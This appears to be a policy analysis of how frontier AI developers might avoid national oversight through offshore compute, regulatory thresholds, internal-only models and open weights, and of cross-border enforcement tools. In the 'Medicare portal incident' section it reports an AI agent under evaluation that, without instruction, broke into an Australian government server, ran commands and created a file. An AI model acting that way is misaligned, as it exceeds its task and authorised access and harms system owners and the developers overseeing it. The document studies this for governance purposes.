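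A Beijing company carried its training data to Malaysia in suitcases, which it would have had little reason to do if the same rules applied in both countries. This is good evidence of jurisdiction shopping, but the company was avoiding an American restriction on chips, not Chinese regulation of AI.

The United States has tried to close both routes. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence for advanced chips even if it operates outside China, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS (2026) said the November rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

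National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the November rule works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives customers from the restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

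12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If each of the 300 Malaysian servers held eight chips of that speed, the engineers had about three times as much. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, and it can apply to chips already in a foreign data centre if the operator later starts renting them to such customers.

BIS claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice about computing capacity, and a data centre that relied on the advice would have a decent defence. Under an exception to the new rule, operators need no licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show people, but they must report using the exception (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026).

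Enforcement will depend heavily on the companies that sell and host the chips. US inspectors can't enter a Malaysian data centre at will, but its owner relies on suppliers for more chips and spare parts. Under the rule, suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and to treat missing information as a warning sign. Nvidia had already told data centres that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. These checks sometimes fail. The same article reports that restricted Nvidia chips had recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

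### Data centres in the Gulf and in orbit

The Persian Gulf states can offer American developers a lot of money and electricity in one place, which Europe can't do yet. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company with close ties to the government, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

Such a project falls under at least two countries' laws. The United Arab Emirates has territorial jurisdiction over the site. The United States can regulate OpenAI and Oracle as American companies, and it can attach conditions to the licences required to export advanced chips to the Emirates. It would keep this licensing power even if OpenAI moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi.

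Its force would fade, however, once the chips were in Abu Dhabi. The United States could refuse to replace them but couldn't easily take them back, and they might be useful for several years. Only the host government could physically seize them. A developer that fled there to escape American oversight would be putting its chips and weights within reach of a government with its own plans for AI, and the developer would have few other places to go.

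Orbital data centres have no host country. They are still mostly proposals, though Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

National law still applies in orbit, because a state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it under the Outer Space Treaty. An American company would also need an FCC licence, as Swarm did, and would usually launch on an American rocket. The one real gap is that US export regulations don't count launching something into space as an export, so a company could send chips into orbit from Florida without the licence it would need to send them to Abu Dhabi.

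To escape US control through this gap, the company would have to register the satellites in another country and run them from ground stations outside the United States. It could look for a small state to sponsor it, as E-Space did with Rwanda. But Redwood Research points out that chip supply would remain a bottleneck even for data centres in space, and a large network would need regular launches. The US government could still put pressure on a company that depends on Nvidia and SpaceX, wherever its satellites are registered.

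### Smaller developers can move more easily

Most of these obstacles grow with the amount of compute a company needs. A developer with a million chips can't hide them, replace them or find another country ready to power them. A developer that needs only 2,000 can rent them in many places, and the November rule doesn't limit how many it rents if its headquarters are in London or Paris. Even a Chinese company can use several hundred before reaching the rule's threshold.

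Small companies are also less likely to provoke a president into declaring an emergency. In 2023, three French researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta founded the AI company Mistral in Paris. The US government did not try to stop them, although Mistral soon competed with American developers.

A start-up that moved abroad would probably not be at the frontier, so its models should be less dangerous than the best ones. But better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In a few years, a company small enough to relocate may be able to train a model that only the largest developers can train today.

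## Can AI developers avoid oversight without moving?

A frontier AI developer can hardly move its chips out of the United States, but it may be able to avoid oversight without moving them. AI laws apply when a company does something specific, such as selling a model in Europe or using more than a set amount of compute. A developer that stops short of that is not covered, even if its office is in the regulator's jurisdiction.

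The most relevant laws are the European Union's AI Act and the laws of three US states. They mostly require developers to assess risks, publish how they manage them and report serious incidents. None requires government approval before a developer trains or releases a model.

### What triggers each law

The AI Act is a market-access rule, meaning one that applies to anyone who supplies a territory, wherever the product was made. It covers companies that place a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks, on the EU market. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that these companies need not be established in the EU.

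The company's duties then depend on the number of operations (single calculations) used to train the model. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, a developer must provide technical documentation and a copyright policy once training reaches 10^23 operations. From 10^25, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The European AI Office can impose these heavier duties on the developer of a smaller model by designating that model.

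California's SB 53 applies to developers that train frontier models, whether or not they sell them. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These definitions don't mention where the developer is based or where it trained the model. California would still need some connection to the company, but any developer with Californian customers has one.

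New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | In force | Basic duties | Heavier duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | 10^23 operations and placed on the EU market | 10^25 operations, or designation | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, under a voluntary code |
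| California SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million as well | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million as well | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million as well | 72 hours |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. (CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days, but Davis Wright Tremaine and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) give it as 72 hours.) Of the three, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

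### Who falls just outside

A chip such as Nvidia's H200 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips would reach the states' threshold in

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 25 million seconds,

or about 290 days. They would reach the EU's upper threshold in 29. A developer that stopped after 250 days would owe the heavier duties if it sold the model in Europe, but would owe nothing under any of the three state laws.

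CSIS cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which put three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that the state thresholds would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. They would probably cover more companies than that, because outsiders have to estimate these figures and developers of newer models rarely publish enough information for an estimate. For the same reason, a regulator may have to take a company's word for whether it exceeds the threshold. SB 53 requires California's technology department, when it recommends new definitions, to consider whether anyone but the developer can verify who is covered.

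The revenue test also leaves out start-ups without sales. One with $5 billion from investors would not be a large developer, however capable its model. The text of SB 53 still gives such companies some duties, although CSIS treats them as uncovered in California. They must publish a short report when they release a model, report critical incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. They don't need a safety framework, and they don't have to tell the state about risks from using the model themselves.

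An established company can't avoid oversight by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales, because the law counts the combined revenue of all companies under common control. The revenue of an investor in a start-up isn't counted if the investor doesn't control it.

Small models are harder to regulate. Developers can train a cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one, a method called distillation, and get much of the same ability with far less compute. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, a provision that CSIS links to the alarm over the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. New York's legislators later removed it. A Michigan bill would cover a $5 million model if its developer had spent $100 million on compute for its models within a year, but the bill is not close to passing. For now, the EU's power of designation is the only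 way under these four laws to impose the heavier duties on a small but dangerous model.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration wants a single light national standard. Congress could impose one through a federal statute that preempts, or overrides, the state laws, but it has so far declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

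The president then tried to discourage state AI laws without an act of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override some state AI laws where the two conflict.

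None of this cancels a state law, but pressure can still lead states to drop or weaken their AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a frontier AI bill with the same thresholds as California's was "unfixable", and that the bill died in that chamber. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

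Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have come closest to overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their first draft in June. Their FRONTIER Act followed in July and would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly cover those three subjects, though the word "new" might exempt laws already enacted.

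In November Trahan proposed turning the clause into a federal minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers that month, which makes a minimum standard more likely than a full override of state laws. As of early December, no federal statute had displaced any of the three laws.

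Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned at a debate that month that some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. Schruers was thinking mainly of smaller businesses. A frontier developer would have to give up California, New York and Illinois together. It would gain little, because a company that trains a large enough model in San Francisco is a frontier developer under SB 53 wherever it sells.

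### One model from training to open weights

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in revenue begins training a model in 2028 and uses 3 × 10^26 operations. If the laws haven't changed by then, its duties depend on what it does with the model.

| Stage | EU AI Act | State laws | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Research and testing exempt until the model is in use or on the market | Company is a frontier developer as soon as it begins | No state has to approve the run |
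| Use inside the company | Disputed | Safety framework must cover it; state gets summaries of risk assessments | No public report on the model; Europe's position unclear |
| Limited release | Applies if a customer is in the EU | Public report, unless the recipient is mainly developing or evaluating the model | Customers described as testers |
| Public release | Applies if the company offers it in the EU | Public report | Serious harm below the states' definition of catastrophe |
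| Open weights | Applies if the company makes them available in the EU | Counts as a release | Copies that other people modify |

One outside customer is enough to trigger California's release duties. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to "a third party", unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The exception covers a laboratory that checks whether the model can help design a virus, but not a bank that uses the model to find flaws in its own software, even if the bank sends back comments. A developer could stretch the exception by calling early customers testers, and the state would have to look at what those customers did with the model.

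Federal officials have some influence at this stage even though no statute covers releases. After Anthropic released its Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026, the White House considered mandatory review before release but settled for a voluntary scheme. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The directive restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to disclose their risks.

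The laws overlap most at public release, but they cover different harms. The states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and a single death. A model that helped thousands of people commit small frauds could therefore fall under the EU's law but not California's, although ordinary fraud laws would apply in both places.

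### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their best models for some time before anyone else can. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. In early 2026 the research organisation METR found that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Some internal models help write code for their successors. Pistillo says researchers worry that automating this work could make progress too fast for anyone to check.

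California has the clearest rules on developers' use of their own models. A large developer's safety framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't request these summaries. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), Illinois will require similar summaries, and its auditors will check whether developers follow their frameworks.

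The AI Act never says whether it covers such use. Pistillo thinks that it mostly does, and his best argument distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model together with the software and tools that let it do things:

1. The act covers a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
2. It covers a model only once the company has placed it on the market. But recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
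3. A model needs tools, computing power and access to the company's code to do much useful work. Nearly every model in serious internal use is therefore part of a system, and the act reaches it that way.

The best objection comes from the same recital, which says the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer would say this describes its research assistant exactly, but a regulator could answer that a system that builds the next commercial model is essential to a product.

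Systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development are also exempt. Pistillo wants to read this exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's law on chemicals, which treats small-scale laboratory research under controlled conditions differently from product development. On that reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception, but not a system that makes commercial training runs more efficient. The distinction is sensible, but a court might not borrow it from a regulation that defines research partly by the tonnes of a chemical involved per year.

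Even if Pistillo is right on every point, the act applies only where there is a link to Europe. It would apply, for example, if OpenAI's staff in Dublin or Paris used an internal system. OpenAI could avoid that by giving access only to staff in San Francisco. It would also have to keep the results out of Europe, because the act covers systems run abroad if their output "is used in the Union", and Pistillo thinks research results sent to European colleagues could count. A developer with no European staff wouldn't have to keep the system or its results from colleagues.

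The gap in oversight is widest for a model the developer never sells. Once a company puts one of the largest models on the EU market, it must manage the model's risks throughout its life, including development. If the company keeps the model for its own researchers in California, only the state has a clear right to be told about it.

### Keeping a product out of Europe

Companies have held AI products back from the EU several times. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information. In July 2024 Meta said the EU would not get its Llama models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It then published the weights under a licence that did not allow people living in the EU, or companies based there, to use those models. Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence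 features from European iPhones in 2024 because of EU competition law, and released them the following spring.

These companies were mostly worried about data protection and competition law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so the cases are weak evidence that the act itself drives products away. But they show that a large company will give up European customers for a while, perhaps partly to put pressure on regulators.

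Withholding a product from the EU is lawful avoidance, because the act regulates what reaches the EU. A useful test for telling avoidance from evasion is whether the arrangement would still work if the regulator knew all the facts. Planktos passed that test when it told US officials it would find another flag for its ship. Swarm failed it, because its satellites could fly only as long as nobody learned that the company had no licence. An AI developer would be evading the law if it understated its training compute, or if it announced that it had left Europe but kept selling there through a reseller.

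Some arrangements that seem to avoid oversight don't, even when companies use them openly. If a company ran its system in Texas for a client in Berlin and emailed the results, the EU's rule on output used in the Union would apply to both the company and the system.

When a developer keeps a model off the European market, customers there lose access to it, but Europe is still exposed to the model's risks, such as cyberattacks on European computers.

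### Who answers for a modified copy?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safety training and run the result on a server in a country with no AI law. The original developer must still comply with the rules on releases, since SB 53 counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deploying it. The EU exempts all but the largest open models from some paperwork.

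The person who modifies the model will usually have far fewer legal duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that person generally becomes the provider of a new model only after using more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the San Francisco company's model, a third is 10^26 operations, and removing safety training takes a tiny fraction of that. SB 53 seems to have the same effect, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used".

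Suppose somebody in a country without AI rules rents out an altered copy of an AI model, and a customer uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The customer has committed a crime, and the host may have too if it knew. But the original developer may have complied with the AI laws, and the person who removed the safeguards may never have crossed the thresholds that would make those laws apply. It is also unclear whether the developer would have to report the attack to California, because it must report incidents involving "its frontier models" and SB 53 doesn't specify whether an altered copy is still one of them.

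A host that offered the copy to Europeans as a chatbot would become the provider of an AI system and take on separate duties. If a developer's licence clearly excludes the EU and a company there builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer state bills. Such a requirement would not have solved this problem, because a developer can't shut down a copy on somebody else's server.

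### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating in the United States broke into an Australian government website. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and nobody had told it to attack anything. OpenAI had not released the agent's underlying model.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in California), the agent failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence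 that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later, in an email to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff noticed the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

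California's SB 53 was in force throughout, but it probably didn't require a report. The law covers unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but an incident involving a few program files is far too small to count. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent did that.

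If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to report it. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which the act allows to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list doesn't include foreign governments. The RAISE Act and SB 315 will set a shorter deadline from January, but Illinois' definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's, and its reports also go to state officials.

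### What Australia could do about it

Australia's authority over the break-in was fairly strong. The agent altered a computer system run by an Australian agency, so Australia could rely on territorial jurisdiction rather than on the more contested argument from effects. Australia's criminal code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence, and covers acts abroad that have their result in Australia.

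Proving the offence would be much harder. Prosecutors would have to show that someone intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. An AI agent isn't a person in law, and apparently nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing. A court can attribute intent to a company whose culture tolerated the offence, but that would be hard to prove from a single research task.

Australian law also gave OpenAI no clear duty to report the breach. Australia had no mandatory reporting for AI incidents, and its data breach rules concern personal information, which the agent doesn't seem to have accessed. A briefing for the minister on 18 September called the breach "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. The government has since begun considering whether the agent's actions broke Australian law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

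Without a reporting rule, OpenAI largely decided when Australia found out. Ministerial staff worried that the company would publicize the breach before the government was ready, and tried to work out the timing from a disclosure schedule OpenAI had announced for other incidents. The official handling the matter planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, but he had no stated power to insist on it.

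An Australian parliamentary committee already looking into AI questioned OpenAI on 6 October, but it could not compel anyone who stayed in California to testify. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised, said that OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to cooperate, since it has staff and customers in Australia and wants governments to trust it.

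At the hearing, OpenAI promised to notify anyone affected immediately, even with partial information, and to support mandatory reporting. The government has set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review of its own systems. The breach has also strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Accounts published by late November recorded no fine or charge.

A reporting rule like New York's would have shortened only part of the delay. If it had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August instead of 10 September. But OpenAI's security team didn't record the breach until nearly eight weeks after the agent broke in, and the company couldn't have reported it before noticing it. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time and had alerted the state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours, according to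 KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

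## Which measures keep rules effective across borders?

OpenAI had commercial reasons to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but no clear legal duty to do so. A government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign company's goodwill has to make breaking its rules more expensive than following them, even when the company's offices and computers are in another country.

### When does a company comply?

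Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, treat AI regulation as a game with three steps:

1. A government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, the company decides whether to comply or evade.
3. If the company evades, the government either steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion.

The company can also leave the market, as Google left China over its censorship laws.

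A company choosing between compliance and evasion has to guess what the government will do next. The following example is invented. Complying with a rule would cost a company $10 million, and evading it would cost $4 million, mostly for lawyers and for routing sales through another country. If the government tolerates evasion, the company evades and saves $6 million. But suppose the company sees a 30% chance that the government will shut it out of a market worth $50 million. The expected cost of evasion, in millions, is now

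4 + 0.3 × 50 = 19,

so the company complies. It would do so at any chance above 12%, the point at which evasion and compliance both cost $10 million.

The company also has to believe the threat. Shutting out a popular product annoys voters and may provoke the company's home government. If the company expects the government making the threat to back down two times out of three, the 30% falls to 10%. The expected cost of evasion is then $9 million, and the company evades.

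Small countries have a harder time deterring evasion. If a country's market is worth only $15 million, a 30% chance of exclusion brings the expected cost of evasion to $8.5 million, which is still cheaper than complying. If five such countries adopted one rule and agreed to exclude violators together, a company that evaded it would risk losing a $75 million market. Its expected cost of evasion would rise to $26.5 million, while it could comply in all five countries for $10 million.

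If the five wrote five different rules instead, the company might have to spend $10 million on each. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments and companies have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. When countries tolerate one another's rules, a company can settle in the most lenient country and sell everywhere from there. When each country applies its own rules to everything sold there, companies can't do this, but they have to build separate versions or give up some markets. According to an analysis in ProMarket, small firms suffer most from this because only large ones can afford to comply everywhere.

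Countries can escape the trade-off by agreeing on common rules. Competition authorities did so to some extent for mergers, because any one of them could block a large international deal and everyone involved wanted to avoid contradictory decisions. AI companies have less reason to push for common rules, since no single regulator can block a model worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where the benefits are clear. They also warn that companies might bring about common rules by persuading every government to adopt weak ones.

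### Five measures compared

Governments have five main ways to make evasion more costly. All have precedents outside AI, and they fail in different ways.

| Measure | Precedent | Main failure | Fit to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that follow nationals abroad | Foreign bribery | The home state doesn't prosecute | Good, but depends on very few governments |
| Market-access rules | Phone chargers in the EU | The company withholds the product | Good for models on sale, poor for internal ones |
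| Checks at choke points | Export controls on weapons technology | Split orders, substitutes and goods already delivered | Very good for large training runs, poor for copies |
| Inspection on arrival | Ports and foreign ships | Ships that avoid strict ports | Weak, because a model needn't arrive anywhere |
| Certification of countries | Money-laundering lists, aviation safety | A powerful state stays out | Good on paper, but nobody has tried it |

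### Laws that follow nationals abroad

If a state's ban covers its citizens and companies wherever they act, they cannot avoid it by moving the activity abroad, at least until they give up their nationality.

The best precedent is the law on bribing foreign officials. The United States made this a crime in 1977, and American companies complained that they were losing contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. Germany let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes until 1999. In 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and several other states signed a convention requiring each to prohibit such bribery. The next year Congress extended the American law to cover US companies and citizens acting entirely abroad. More than forty countries have now joined the convention, so an exporter can't easily excuse bribery by pointing to a rival with a laxer home government.

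But many members of the convention have brought few or no cases. The witnesses and documents are usually in another country, and a government gains little by punishing a company that has just won a large contract. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law because he thought it put US companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines.

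Laws that apply to companies based on their nationality would suit frontier AI fairly well, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A US statute could require an American company to assess a model's risks wherever it trains the model, which would remove one reason to put a data centre abroad. But the world would then depend on the US and Chinese governments, which both want their own companies to win.

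A founder can also set up a separate company in another country, as one of the embryo-editing founders did in the Cayman Islands. The United Kingdom's Bribery Act of 2010 offers a partial answer. It makes a company liable for failing to prevent bribery by anyone who works on its behalf, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. The act also applies to foreign companies that do business in Britain. An AI law could similarly hold a developer responsible for a subsidiary or contractor that trains a model for it abroad. Such a law would be less effective against a founder who cuts all ties with the original company.

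### Market-access rules

A market-access rule works on any company that wants to sell in that market, wherever it is based. It can also change what the company sells elsewhere, as California's exhaust limits did. Scholars call this the "Brussels effect" when the EU sets the rule. A familiar recent case is Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them. In *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory 'sandwich'*, Bertuzzi and Miller (2026) think Europe's market is large and profitable enough to push AI companies to comply with the AI Act, while California regulates most of the leading ones at home.

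Lancieri and colleagues are less confident, because Meta and Apple have both delayed AI products in Europe. The answer may depend on the kind of rule. A developer can easily switch off a feature for European users, so a rule about features will probably change little elsewhere. But training a second frontier model just for Europe would be expensive, so a rule about how developers test a model or protect its weights would tend to improve the model everyone else uses too.

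Companies can avoid rules in subtler ways than leaving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) lists ways to practise "avoision" of the AI Act, meaning conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion that defeats a law's purpose without clearly breaking it. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* warns that companies can operate from places with permissive rules and reach markets with strict ones through intermediaries. The usual remedy is to make the intermediary responsible, as the European Commission's guidelines already do in some cases.

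Market-access rules have little hold on a model kept for internal use, because the developer has no sales of it to lose.

### Checks at choke points and intermediaries

A state can require whoever controls a choke point, an input or intermediary that an actor cannot do without, to check customers first. Swarm's satellites reached orbit because no one had to check for a licence before launch. Its broker soon began asking customers for one.

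For frontier AI, the obvious choke points are chips and the data centres that rent them out. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that countries license every data centre with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. Operators would have to account for all the chips they bought from manufacturers, protect models from theft, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Penalties could include losing the licence. They also suggest a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, so regulators would know who owns it.

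A limit of 1,000 chips leaves a reasonable margin. If 10,000 H200 chips can reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 290 days, 1,000 would need about eight years. To finish in 290 days without using a licensed data centre, a developer would have to split the work among at least ten smaller ones. That is technically awkward, but Trager and colleagues are worried enough about it to want operators to report customers who try. They also propose licensing any model trained with more than 10^24 operations. That threshold would be much easier to get around, because 1,000 of today's chips could reach it in a month.

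A country that imposes controls at a choke point on its own may lose the business to another supplier. Exporters of weapons technology have dealt with this through four multilateral groups, which cover missile, nuclear, chemical and biological, and conventional arms technology. Members share information about sensitive exports. Trager and colleagues also highlight the "no undercut" policy, which makes it harder for a buyer refused by one member to find another exporter willing to sell.

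Export control groups can be slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related technology, decides by consensus and includes Russia. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on chip-making machines similar to the American ones without waiting for the group to agree. They could do this because so few countries make the machines, which is also why the machines are an effective choke point.

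Choke points probably suit frontier training better than any other measure. A supplier can refuse to sell chips before any harm occurs, and even a developer with no customers needs them. Choke points work much less well once training is over, because a copy of the finished model runs on far fewer chips, and chips already delivered remain usable for years. More efficient training will also weaken any fixed limit on chips.

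### What ports do about ships from lax registries

Shipowners have shopped for jurisdictions for about a century. Many states register foreign-owned ships for a fee, a practice known as offering a flag of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together account for more than 40% of the world's tonnage. Some of the big registries have good safety records, but an owner who wants to skimp on maintenance or wages can look for a registry that rarely checks.

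In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. France suffered the damage but had no say in how Liberia supervised its ships. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of visiting ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a voluntary arrangement that now has 27 members.

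A port inspector boards a foreign ship, checks its certificates and condition, and can order repairs or detain the ship until the crew or owner makes them. The standards come from international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. Ports also apply them to ships whose flag states never joined those conventions, so a country can't attract shipowners to its registry simply by not joining.

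Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU*. Inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, or 60%, and detained 688 ships. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 4.03% in 2024 but slightly below the 4.25% of 2022, as Paris MoU (2026) reports. Members also banned ships from their ports 19 times, more than in the previous few years. Fire safety was the most common problem, at 16.8% of deficiencies.

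These figures don't show whether shipping is getting safer. Inspectors pay more attention to ships they consider risky, so a better method of choosing them would raise the detention rate even if the ships had not changed. Regions are hard to compare for the same reason. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) reports 8,999 safety exams and a detention rate of only 0.85%. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* reports a record 35,546 inspections and a falling detention rate.

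The most useful part of the system may be how it penalises bad registries. The Paris MoU ranks every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years on a white, grey or black list, according to how often inspectors detained its ships. The ranking feeds into each ship's risk profile, so ships under a lax flag face more inspections and delays, which owners have to weigh against the lower fees. A similar list covers the private organisations that certify ships for flag states. Asia-Pacific ports were also due to begin publishing lists of the best and worst shipping companies in 2026.

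Port inspection fails when a ship doesn't need to use strict ports. Old tankers carrying sanctioned oil sail between countries with lax checks, so inspectors in Rotterdam never see them. Inspections also focus on a ship's current condition, so an inspector who boarded an iron-fertilization vessel a month after the release might find nothing wrong.

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a port, where officials could inspect it as it crosses a border. A person in Paris can use a model running on a server in Texas. A country can inspect the data centres it hosts, but a developer under suspicion does not have to use one there.

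The lists would transfer to AI better than the inspections would. AI regulators could keep a shared database of developers, auditors and national authorities whose assurances proved wrong. A model from a developer with a poor record would then get a closer look before a European company could use it. Once Illinois's audit rule takes effect, a list of auditors whose clients later had serious incidents would make it riskier to choose a lenient auditor. However, such a list would need many more cases than the few frontier developers can supply. The Paris members draw on thousands of inspections a year.

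### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues go further and propose certifying countries instead of companies. States would set up an International AI Organization to write minimum standards and certify each country that adopted and enforced them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries. A country that tried to attract developers with weak rules would lose access to members' markets and possibly to their chips.

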